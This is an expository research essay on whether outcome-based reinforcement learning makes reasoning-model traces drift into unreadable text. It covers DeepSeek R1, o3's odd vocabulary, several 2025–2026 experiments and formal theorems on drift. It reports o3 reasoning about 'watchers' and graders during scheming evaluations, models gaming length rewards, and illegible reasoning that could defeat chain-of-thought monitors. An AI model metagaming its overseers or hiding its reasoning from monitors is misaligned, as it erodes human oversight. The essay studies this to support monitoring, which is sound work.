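| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The warm start sharply lowered the maths and science scores, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered much of the loss, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on two of the four tests. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that readable traces are worse for maths and science. For instance, R1-Zero's training used about 101,000 hours of processor time and R1's used about 41,000.

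DeepSeek had to clean up R1's output repeatedly. The 600,000 traces came from a model already trained with the warm start and the language reward, but DeepSeek says the model's output was still sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". In the last stage, the company lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures made the text incoherent.

### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, drifted in a different way. It kept to English but developed a strange vocabulary. On one chemistry question, its trace goes from "But vantage illusions parted" to "Ok overshadow" and then "Let's compute". It also often uses "disclaim", "marinade" and a capitalised "Myself". Sometimes o3 repeats a string of these words many times before it continues with the problem.

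In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research measured this in a paper on training models not to scheme. They compared word frequencies in o3's traces with those in ordinary web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces. The odd words were more common on science questions than in the tests for scheming, so o3 didn't use them only when it might have something to hide.

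Such a ratio shows how unusual the writing is, but not whether a word has changed its meaning. A single loop can add dozens of uses that carry no information.

Later evidence comes from checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from before its safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make the model more capable. The paper is mainly about *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when this isn't part of the task as presented. It also reports that the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on, but became more frequent as training continued and referred more often to graders or overseers outside the scenario.

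The model also used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, apparently after Redwood Research. In five tests for scheming, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 also sometimes correctly wrote that it was being tested but named Redwood Research as the tester.

These words changed meaning during training that aimed at capability, which is better evidence of semantic drift than the word counts are. But the model was also reasoning more about oversight, so a fairly natural word for overseers, like "watchers", would refer to them more often even without drift. "Redwood" moved further from its ordinary meaning, though a reader who knew the organisation could probably guess the connection. These uses are hard to spot because they look normal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find them, while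 "disclaim" and "illusions" stood out at once.

The heavy repetition seems to have arisen later. OpenAI gave its o-series models the kind of safety training described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them explicitly before it answers. Schoen concluded from a few released traces that loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before this training and resulted from it. If so, supervising a trace can make it less readable, at least when the supervision targets something other than readability. Traces from before the safety training were still odd, though, and one contains the phrase "using code to compute is parted of conversation".

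### Fourteen models, and one unreliable host

In October 2025, Arun Jose published *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of how common illegible reasoning traces were. Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then graded each trace, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. Jose reported illegible traces from many reasoning models, but not from Anthropic's Claude models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.30, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, averaged 3.78.

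Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model answer correctly. When Jose removed the illegible parts and made the model answer from the rest, accuracy fell by about half. But across 100 sampled traces for each of 100 questions, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness overall (r = 0.061).

The two results are compatible, because a model may need the trace it has written and still do equally well, on average, with a more readable one. With a near-zero correlation, an outcome reward would also be roughly neutral between the two kinds of trace. On many individual questions, however, the more legible traces did better or worse, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average.

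The R1 figure turned out to be unreliable. Jose had used the model through hosting companies, which run copies of open models on their own computers. In 2026 a critic of the paper repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code and a different host:

| DeepSeek-R1 on 100 questions, 3 attempts each | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
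| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The rest of the answers were partly correct. No trace from the new host scored above 5, and the critic found none of them meaningfully illegible.

Both hosts seem to have used the same compressed number format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. The accuracy figures suggest that the original host's setup was faulty. On questions where the original traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. A badly configured server can make R1 produce nearly random tokens, even in its final answers. Much of the gibberish probably came from a fault in how the model was run and had little to do with outcome training.

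Jose accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and said that comparing the hosts' accuracy beforehand would have been the right check. The grader had also inflated the scores of some traces that were hard to follow but still legible. Jose thought the Qwen results might be less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident. Jose still maintained that illegible reasoning can help a model reach an answer, even if legible reasoning would have helped more, and that this would still be a problem for a monitor that can't read the reasoning.

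The rerun doesn't affect DeepSeek's own reports about R1-Zero, or the evidence on o3. But it removes most of the support for the idea that R1 still wrote gibberish in a large share of its traces after supervised training.

### Text that only accompanied success

A model may keep writing "vantage" or "marinade", even if the words don't help, because they are *vestigial text*, meaning text that training reinforced only because it appeared in successful attempts.

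Suppose a model works carefully in half of its rollouts and hastily in the other half. Careful rollouts succeed 80% of the time and hasty ones 40%, so the average is 60%. The word "vantage" does nothing for the answer, but the model happens to write it in 30% of careful traces and only 10% of hasty ones. The success rate among rollouts that contain "vantage" is then

(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.70

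Rollouts containing "vantage" have an average advantage of +0.10, and those without it have −0.025. The update reinforces every token of a successful rollout, so "vantage" becomes more common along with the careful work. Once the model works carefully every time, the word no longer predicts success, so on average the updates stop changing its frequency and the outcome reward does not remove it.

A length penalty would tend to remove a useless word. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model that rarely wrote the word would too, though a refreshed reference like R1-Zero's protects less against it.

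The word rises in this way only if it happens to be correlated with success. If it were equally common in careful and hasty traces, the updates would average to zero and only sampling luck would change its frequency. Consistent with this, a Meta paper on training a coding model reports that gibberish usually earned lower rewards and declined early in training, but could increase later when some successful rollouts happened to contain it, especially in long software-engineering tasks.

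Deleting text to see whether accuracy drops is an imperfect test of whether the text is vestigial, because deletion changes other things too. Jose's cuts may have removed useful steps within the illegible passages, and they left the model to continue from a kind of trace it had never seen in training. A word that is useless at first can also acquire a function later, such as cueing the model to begin a careful check.

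People who disagree about most of the evidence on o3 still accept that its exact repetitions probably do nothing. One researcher asked o3 to explain a string of words that it often uses in its traces. In its trace, o3 tried ciphers, initials and synonyms, then fell into a loop of the same words and repeated one 14-word phrase 14 times. It never connected the string with its own habit of using those words. The researcher thought this suggested that the words had no hidden meaning for the model. Schoen replied that how a model interprets words in a prompt may reveal little about how it uses them in a trace. Isolated words are harder to dismiss, because deleting one can remove a necessary part of the sentence, such as the subject "watchers" in "watchers might check".

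### Is drift the default?

By 2026 this evidence had led to a dispute about what outcome training does when nobody tries to keep the trace readable. Schoen argues that significant semantic drift is the default. On this view, the trace is likely to become like the private notes of someone who has used the same abbreviations for years, which an outsider can no longer follow, rather than a wholly new language. If a company's models write tidy, friendly English in the trace, something in training probably rewarded it.

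Critics reply that o3 is the exception. They found that reasoning traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and other models are much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If outcome training tended to produce writing like o3's, at least one other developer with a simple method and little interest in legibility should have seen the same result. The critics suspect that o3's writing comes from a poor starting point or a fault in OpenAI's training. They also count o3 and GPT-5 as a single observation, since GPT-5 may share o3's base model or have learned from its traces.

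This breadth is the critics' best evidence, but it comes mainly from people's impressions from reading traces. Outsiders also rarely know what pressure a developer put on the trace. Anthropic is the most disputed case. It has said that it directly rewarded traces during reinforcement learning until it stopped with Claude 4.5, but that later models still learned from earlier models' traces before reinforcement learning began. It also accidentally showed traces to graders in some training episodes of several recent models. Schoen therefore argues that Claude's readable traces can't count as evidence about unsupervised training.

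The critics object that no model could count against the argument if an unreadable trace supports it and a readable one only suggests hidden supervision. They add that the graders who saw Claude's traces by accident had no instructions about what to do with them, so the effect on readability is hard to predict. OpenAI deliberately supervised o3's traces and apparently made them worse. Schoen replies that training a model to imitate reasoning about safety rules is different from rewarding it when a grader likes its trace, and that only the second would be expected to favour polished prose.

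Both objections seem right to me as far as they go, and together they mean that the readability of a finished commercial model is weak evidence of what outcome training produces by default. Evidence from within a single training process is more informative. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model drifted towards mixed languages when it was trained without the language reward but otherwise in the same way, and o3's words shifted in meaning between checkpoints. Both cases support the claim that outcome training can produce drift without a push towards unreadable text. Neither comes close to showing that traces usually become unreadable, and the critics say that even R1-Zero's traces were easier to read than o3's.

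Part of the disagreement is about what counts as drift. One critic examined DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty on length and a reward for consistent language. On logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces became clipped as they went on, dropping verbs such as "is" and the spaces after commas. The shorthand didn't save many tokens, which is a reason to doubt that it was the start of a compressed private language. "Dog" takes one token and the abbreviation "Dg" takes two. A longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out.

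The model occasionally wrote in Chinese, and some of that text contained a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically and choose the wrong character from several that sound the same. The model doesn't type phonetically, so it presumably learned the mistake from human writing.

This is good evidence that the shorthand came from the pretrained prior, and evidence against the theory that models compress their thoughts into ever more efficient codes. It bears less on drift that happens because the reward doesn't directly favour readable wording. In the old translation game, for example, the writer replaced "child" with "punk", which was no more efficient either. A trace can also keep the style of human notes while words like "watchers" or "Redwood" gradually change meaning.

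### Warm starts, inherited traces and spillover

The dispute brings out several anchors that keep reasoning readable besides the pretrained prior, the KL penalty and the limits of sampling. One is a supervised warm start, which changes the odds before reinforcement learning begins. The model in the earlier example writes 15 readable correct traces for every drifted one. If a developer samples its correct traces and filters out nine in ten of the drifted ones, the odds in the remaining data are 150 to 1. A model that learns to match those data starts reinforcement learning with odds ten times higher. It then samples drifted traces less often, and sharpening amplifies a larger initial advantage for readable ones.

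The filter helps only against faults it can detect. DeepSeek's rules caught repetition and mixed languages, but they would have missed a fluent trace that used an ordinary word in a new sense. The next model would then have learned that use from the warm start.

Training on an earlier model's traces therefore passes on both good and bad habits. This may explain why Claude's traces stayed readable after Anthropic stopped rewarding them directly, and why GPT-5 shares some of o3's vocabulary, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that GPT-5 learned from o3's traces. A developer who begins each model's training with the previous model's output could keep a clean style for years without directly rewarding it again. But small changes would also build up unless someone checked for them.

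Direct supervision is stronger because it continues during reinforcement learning, but its effect depends on what it scores. R1's language reward scored the choice of language, and its harmlessness reward scored the safety of the whole response, including the trace. Neither tested whether a reader could follow the argument. Rewarding a clear and pleasant style is more likely to keep the prose readable, but the model may also learn to write whatever the grader rewards.

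The remaining anchor is *spillover*, which occurs when training on the answer changes the trace. Suppose a reward judges only how clearly the model writes its answer y, after a trace z. The update is

advantage × [gradient of log p(z | x) + gradient of log p(y | x, z)]

The first gradient reinforces whatever trace came before a well-rated answer. If readable traces lead to clear answers 90% of the time and drifted traces 70% of the time, the readable ones receive 0.2 more reward on average, even though the grader never sees them. A developer can remove this effect by leaving the trace out of the update for that reward. The second gradient's effect on the trace is harder to prevent, because it changes weights that the model also uses to write the trace. A model that learns to write clearer answers may write more clearly everywhere.

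DeepSeek scored R1's helpfulness on the final summary alone, to minimize interference with the reasoning. Training on the summary may still have made the reasoning more readable, because the same weights produce both, but nobody has measured the effect. Such spillover isn't always enough, since OpenAI's o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted" in its reasoning traces while writing normal English in its answers.

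### Why outsiders can't settle it

In a controlled test, researchers would give several copies of one base model the same warm start, train them all with the same outcome reward at large scale, and vary only the supervision of the trace. They would then compare the traces at regular intervals, on properly configured servers. No developer of a leading model has published such a test, and outsiders can't reconstruct one from finished models because they don't know how those models were trained.

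R1 is among the better-documented cases, yet *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the exact make-up of its warm-start data is unknown. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes its reinforcement learning in general terms and says that the models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. Without more detail, quite different explanations remain possible. The essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* suggests that o3's traces formed under adversarial pressure, as could happen if training penalized a model for openly planning to cheat. It notes that OpenAI has never explained why the traces were so obscure. The idea is speculative, and the odd words that appeared before safety training neither confirm it nor rule it out, because the earlier stage could have included penalties that OpenAI hasn't described.

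Even a model trained without a warm start may have learned from other models' writing. DeepSeek pretrained R1-Zero's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As more model output reaches the web, base models will learn more from it, including any habits left by the earlier models' training. Smaller experiments can control for this by starting every run from the same model and changing one setting at a time.

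## 2026: Training experiments and a proof about drift

In January 2026, a team from SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, published experiments of this kind in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. They hoped to produce a model that reasons well in text nobody can read, so that other researchers could study it. They started with two small Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's output. They ran GRPO on maths problems and varied the sampling temperature, the KL term and a target length for responses. Grok 4 Fast, a language model, rated how readable the traces were.

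### Nonsense between readable steps

At lower temperatures the traces mostly stayed normal. On GSM8K's school maths problems, nonsense appeared when the team used a temperature of 1.5 with a small *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. In several runs the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more nonsense as training went on, while its accuracy rose or held steady. When the team lowered the temperature to 1.3 or removed the bonus, they saw little or no nonsense.

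One question is how many weeks Carrie must babysit at $80 a week to buy an $800 phone after trading in her old one for $240. The trace contains a plain-English calculation that she needs $560, which takes 7 weeks, with scraps of Korean, Thai and web-programming code between the steps. Removing the scraps would leave a complete solution. The team found the same pattern in nearly all their examples and concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense. They based this on reading the traces. They suggest training on cleaned-up copies as a better check, but did not do so.

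A toy calculation shows why a temperature of 1.5 can give much different results from 1.3. Suppose the model gives one sensible next token a probability of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 100,000 others. It picks one of the others 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 7% at 1.3, and about 32% at 1.5. Much of the nonsense in these rollouts therefore probably came from the sampling procedure, and training rewarded models that could reach the answer despite it.

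The entropy bonus also directly rewards improbable text, so the GSM8K runs don't test an outcome reward on its own. The team came closer with a longer run, training the smaller model at a temperature of 1.5 without the bonus on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger collection. This model eventually wrote some nonsense even when sampled at a temperature of 1, so it had learned the habit. One trace contains "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees", where "FFFFFF" appears in place of a word like "I". The odd tokens mostly replaced filler words, and the model could easily work around them. The team doesn't know why this run produced nonsense without the bonus.

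### Length budgets and a reward for being different

The team thought a tight length budget might force the model to compress its reasoning into a code. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.002 for every token the response was over or under its target length, so a correct response that was 500 tokens too long scored zero.

In a short run with the 7-billion-parameter model, responses to problems with a 10-token budget shrank to about 270 tokens, and accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.8% on problems with a 500-token budget. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, the model learned to use exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped calculating. One problem asks by how many metres A beats B in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. The model wrote that the speeds and the difference in times were known and that the result was 14 metres, but the correct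 answer is 56. In a third run, the budgets shrank gradually, and responses ended up at about 180 tokens on average. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent.

Pressure to be brief removed the reasoning instead of encoding it. Pressure to be long may be worse for readability. One reader of the post trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on forecasting questions, with a penalty for straying from a target length. When the target was longer than the model could usefully fill, its traces turned into rambling near-nonsense, and higher temperatures sped this up. The reader had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it makes sense that a model with nothing useful to add would pad.

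The most direct attempt to cause drift used a negative KL coefficient, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference model. The models often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. The punctuation increases the divergence without disturbing the reasoning that earns the rest of the reward. When the team also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, the output of models trained with a coefficient of −0.05 often stayed fully readable through two passes over GSM8K.

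These results are reassuring about one route to unreadable reasoning, but the conditions were easy. The models were small, had already learned from R1's cleaned-up traces and could solve most GSM8K problems from the start. To save computing power, the team trained only a small set of added weights. A temperature of 1.5 is unrealistic, and it garbles final answers as well as traces. The team acknowledges that longer training might also have given the nonsense a function.

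### What a trace discloses and whether the answer depends on it

Two other studies from 2026 used known training recipes and measured properties close to readability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning that something improper influenced its answer. They planted misleading hints in the questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. A second language model, acting as the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced ones it clears. A monitor that catches 75% and clears 90% scores about 0.68.

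This test scores whether a trace discloses a particular influence in a form another model can recognise, which is closer to measuring faithfulness and coverage than readability. A trace that never mentions the hint fails even if its English is flawless, and a badly written trace that mentions it can pass.

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and the same 1.5-billion-parameter R1 imitator for 800 steps on different kinds of data. "Instruction following" in the table means tasks where a program checks whether a response meets stated constraints.

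| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, even though the reward did not target it. The first column uses the best checkpoint of the period, so noise alone would make it somewhat positive. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains largely to sharpening, because checkpoints with less random outputs usually scored higher. On medical questions, for example, the correlation between randomness and score in the smaller model was −0.82. They suggest that the model settles on a narrower set of reasoning patterns that are easier for a monitor to follow.

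This agrees with the earlier calculation in which sharpening favoured readable traces, but it is a correlation across checkpoints, and nobody varied the sharpening directly. Higher scores also correlated with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the trace. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention them more often. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

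They also found that the smaller model's average score depended on how hard its training problems were. It was 0.39 with easy maths problems, 0.36 with medium ones and 0.21 with hard ones. They think correct answers on the hard set were too rare for training to sharpen the model much.

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues measured whether reasoning traces are *causally important* and whether they are *sufficient*. To test causal importance, they cut each trace off after every token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far the probability of its eventual answer differed from the probability after the full trace. If cutting the trace makes no difference, the model's answer was in effect already determined. To test sufficiency, they removed the stated answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. A trace is sufficient if GPT-4o-mini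 gives the same answer both times.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning traces fell on 19 of the 40 and their sufficiency fell on 17. On the puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer with no trace did about as well as one trained with a trace. On the rest, the model trained with a trace did better by 0.18 on average. The reward apparently did not stop the traces from getting worse on these measures where the model didn't need them.

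Sufficiency comes closer to readability, because an outside reader has to get something from the text. But that reader is a language model, and a readable trace can still fail if it has no useful content. In one case, a Llama model's trace for a number puzzle ended up as the words "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the instructions.

On the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems, however, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Across the puzzles, sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. An outcome reward can evidently make traces more informative when the model has to work through the steps to earn it.

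### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University, published the most formal treatment of the problem in October 2026. They imagine a fixed distribution of human language, which gives the probability that a person would respond to a prompt x with a certain trace z and answer y. The language drift of a model is then

drift = average over prompts x of [sum over all z and y of human(z, y | x) × log(human(z, y | x) / model(z, y | x))]

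This is the KL divergence of the model from human language. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has the human distribution, but the proofs only require that it exists. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that human language gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

Because of the direction of the divergence, the sum weights each text by how often people write it. A model's drift therefore increases a lot if it rarely writes something that people do write, but only a little if it writes things that people almost never write. Suppose people solve the pencil problem in full sentences half the time and in brief notes the other half, and practically never in the "tallow" code. The drift of five possible models would be as follows.

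| What the model writes | Drift |
|---|---|
| Sentences and notes equally often, like people | 0 |
| Code half the time, otherwise like people | 0.69 |
| Code 99% of the time, otherwise like people | 4.6 |
| Full sentences, with notes one time in a million | 6.2 |
| Full sentences every time | infinite |

By this definition, a model that writes in code 99% of the time has drifted less than one that almost always writes clear sentences. A model that always writes in one plain English style has drifted infinitely far. Every proof below depends on this definition, so a large drift in the theorems does not necessarily mean the text is unreadable.

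### Theorem 1: reward permits unlimited drift

Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. Their first theorem states that, for any starting model and any task, such sequences can reach as much drift as you like. The proof constructs one:

- For each prompt, pick the trace z\* that people are least likely to write, and the answer y\* that is most likely to be correct.
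- Define an ideal model that always writes z\* and then y\*. No model can earn a higher reward.
- Mix the two models, so that model n behaves like the starting model with probability 1/(n + 1) and like the ideal model otherwise.

As n grows, the reward rises towards the maximum, and the probability of every other output is divided by n + 1. People write those outputs, so the drift grows by about the logarithm of n + 1. Suppose the starting model is right 32% of the time and each question has one correct answer. Model 9 is then right 93% of the time, and its drift is about 2.3 higher than the starting model's. Model 999 is right 99.9% of the time, and its drift is about 6.9 higher than the starting model's.

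The proof is sound, but it shows only that the reward permits drift. The sequence can consist of just the starting and final models, with no training method connecting them. The definition does not include how often the starting model would write z\*, how small the updates are, or any KL penalty. Yet the best model under a fixed KL penalty keeps the original odds between equally rewarded traces.

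The proof also works if z\* is a clear English solution. A model that always writes that one solution gives every other human response a probability of zero, so its drift is infinite. But the idea behind the theorem still holds. If we instead measured the share of unreadable traces and let z\* be gibberish, the same mixture would push that share towards 100% while the reward kept rising.

A more serious gap concerns computation. The ideal model writes the right answer after z\* by definition. A real network has to calculate the answer, and on a hard problem it needs the trace to hold its intermediate results, as Korbak and colleagues emphasise. The text that people are least likely to write need not contain those results. The construction is plausible for problems that the network can solve without a trace. But if a problem needs a long derivation, an unreadable trace would have to be a working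 code that the network had learned to use, and the theorem doesn't show that a network could learn one.

### Theorem 2: imitation has a ceiling

The second theorem covers supervised training. Here a run is any sequence of models in which each predicts a fixed distribution of training texts at least as well as the one before. By this theorem, drift in such runs can't exceed some finite limit.

The proof puts a ceiling on the model's drift from human language by combining two limits. The distance between human language and the training texts is fixed before training begins. The model's distance from the training texts is also limited, because it never predicts them worse than it did at the start. A model that gave some ordinary human response a probability close to zero would predict the training texts very badly, since they include that response at least occasionally.

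The ceiling can be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of the probability that people write a text to its probability in the training distribution. If people write some text with probability one in a million and the training distribution gives it probability one in 10⁶⁰, the largest ratio is at least 10⁵⁴. A ceiling that high, though finite, still allows traces nobody could read.

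The theorem also requires the training distribution to give every text some probability. A real dataset is finite, and a model that memorised it exactly would give every other text zero probability, which again means infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller avoid this by treating the dataset as a sample from a broader distribution. They compare the most drift that each kind of training allows, and acknowledge that a given supervised run may drift more than a reinforcement-learning run on the same task.

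### Theorem 3: limiting drift limits reward

The third theorem, which has the most worrying interpretation, is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't both prevent drift and maximise reward, and that advancing the frontier with RLVR means accepting more and more drift.

The proof starts with a model that has the highest possible reward. This model always gives the best answer, so it gives wrong answers a probability of zero. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the model has infinite drift. Mixing a little of it into the best model within some drift limit raises the reward. No model within the limit has a higher reward than that best model, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

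In this argument, the drift comes from the answers. Suppose people who solve the pencil problem write 29 in 90% of cases and 31 in the other 10%, whatever their working looks like. Suppose also that a model writes the same traces as people, in the same proportions, and that training changes only how often it gets the answer wrong.

| How often the model answers 31 | Expected reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
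| 10%, like people | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| One time in a million | 0.999999 | 1.06 |
| Never | 1 | infinite |

The drift grows without limit although no word of any trace has changed. The table also shows that a limit on drift may reduce accuracy very little, since a developer who capped it at 0.60 would lose one correct answer in 10,000. The theorem proves that the loss is above zero but does not establish its size, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

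If we measured drift in the trace alone, the theorem would be false within its own framework. A model could write traces exactly as people do and always follow them with the right answer, which would earn the maximum reward with no drift.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the traces needn't change, but argue that this still counts as drift. They give the example of a model that copies human traces on a task people usually get wrong, but then answers correctly. It would write bad reasoning followed by good answers, so its traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

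That is a fair objection to a model that copies human traces, but the model could instead write correct reasoning in clear prose. People rarely produce a correct solution to a very hard problem, so such a trace is improbable as human language, and writing it often would add to the drift. A person could still read it, just as mathematicians can follow a colleague's new proof that almost nobody else would have written. The definition measures how likely people are to write a text, not whether they can understand it, so on the hardest problems the drift can be large even when the reasoning is readable.

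The theorem therefore doesn't show that keeping traces readable must lower reward. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on it. They cite DeepSeek's language-consistency reward as evidence that it does, but that reward lowered only the coding scores, and only slightly. They also doubt that mixing languages is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too.

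Yu and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. When they added a reward for sufficient traces, sufficiency rose and accuracy stayed about the same. For eight puzzles on which outcome training had left the traces nearly useless, they also tried first training the model on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 of these examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.65, versus less than 0.1 without them. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% in the runs with larger numbers of them. More informative traces came with no loss of reward here, though sufficiency isn't the same as readability, and small models on puzzles may not resemble frontier systems.

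### Do new tasks cause drift?

Sullivan and Koller recognise that reward can allow drift without causing it, so they add a hypothesis about when drift occurs. If a model can already solve a task, training only has to sharpen its existing behaviour, and its language should hardly change. If the task is new to the model, training has to produce new behaviour, and new ways of writing may appear as a side effect.

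They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using three small pretrained models with no further tuning. They trained each model with a variant of GRPO and, separately, by supervised training on worked solutions, with five random seeds per method. For two of the models, the problems were hard enough to stand in for a new task, though school maths is not new in itself.

To tell sharpening from new behaviour, the researchers used a quirk of untrained models, which don't stop after answering but go on to invent and solve another question, so scoring the last answer marks many correct solutions wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model got 41% of problems right with its first answer and another 20% with its last. Training raised its score to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. The Llama and Gemma models rarely gave a correct answer anywhere,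 so they had to learn more.

As a substitute for readability, they measured how well three other small language models could guess each trace's final answer without seeing the question. They cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and had the models guess from the part before each cut. The "outside readers" column gives the area between the guessing curves for the two training methods, and a negative number means the supervised model's traces were easier to follow. In the last column, the readers were models trained in the same way from other seeds.

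| Model | Correct before training (first answer + last answer) | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Gap, outside readers | Gap, sibling readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% + 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% + 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% + 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The outside readers found the reinforcement-learning traces harder to follow for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen, as the hypothesis predicts. The result held when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, where the gaps were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen. They also confirmed that the models used their traces by swapping a Llama model's trace for one of similar length from another question, which lowered the probability of its original answer by roughly 0.6.

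The drift was mild, with small semantic slips in otherwise readable English. In one question, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. The supervised Llama model subtracts $30 and gets $70. The one trained by reinforcement learning writes that "The total cost of the dog is $100", then also gets $70 for the grooming. On another question it writes "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25. A model of this size might make such slips without any drift, and Sullivan and Koller say that their traces never became as illegible as some from frontier models.

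The comparison has other weaknesses. Supervised training taught the models to write like the worked solutions in GSM8K, which may have made their traces easier to follow. Sullivan and Koller don't report legibility scores for the untrained models, so a negative gap could mean that reinforcement learning made traces harder to follow or that supervised training made them easier to follow. The test also depends on how early a trace reveals its answer. The Llama traces from reinforcement learning often restate the facts of the question, so a reader who sees only the first half learns less about the answer, even if every sentence is clear.

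The contrast between new and familiar tasks is based on three models and one dataset, and the task was familiar only to Qwen. Qwen also differs from the other two models in more than its starting accuracy. Yu and colleagues' result on hard competition maths may also count against the hypothesis, since accuracy rose fivefold and the traces became more useful to an outside reader. But some of the accuracy gain could have come from learning the answer format, as it did for Qwen on GSM8K, and they didn't run the check that would show whether it did.

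Sullivan and Koller also conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, so a model may be unable to monitor another even when both were trained on the same data. They infer this from the last column, where Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning understood their siblings' traces less well than the supervised models did. But this comparison changes the readers as well as the traces, and the reinforcement-learning models were less accurate, so they may have been worse readers. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was also smaller with sibling readers than with outside readers. A better test would compare how well a model completes its own traces with how well it completes a sibling's. In the SPAR experiments, odd tokens such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared under several random seeds, so at least some drift repeats from run to run.

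## 2025–2026: Whether drift should grow with more optimization

These experiments used small models and fairly short runs. Most of the worry about readability concerns frontier models, whose developers keep adding reinforcement learning. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that under the older recipe of pretraining followed by tuning on human ratings, "nearly all optimization pressure came from data either generated or evaluated by humans". They predicted that because reasoning models rely heavily on outcome rewards instead, their training might stop encouraging legibility, "especially if compute devoted to reasoning training is scaled up significantly".

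The prediction is conditional on heavy reliance on outcome rewards and a large increase in compute. It is also cautious, with no estimate of how fast readability should fall. The evidence for it is the older work on language drift, including the game with cartoon scenes. That work shows that drift can happen, but small networks that send each other captions are a poor guide to how fast it would happen in a large reasoning model. Korbak and colleagues list as an open question how much optimization pressure a model can undergo before monitoring stops working.

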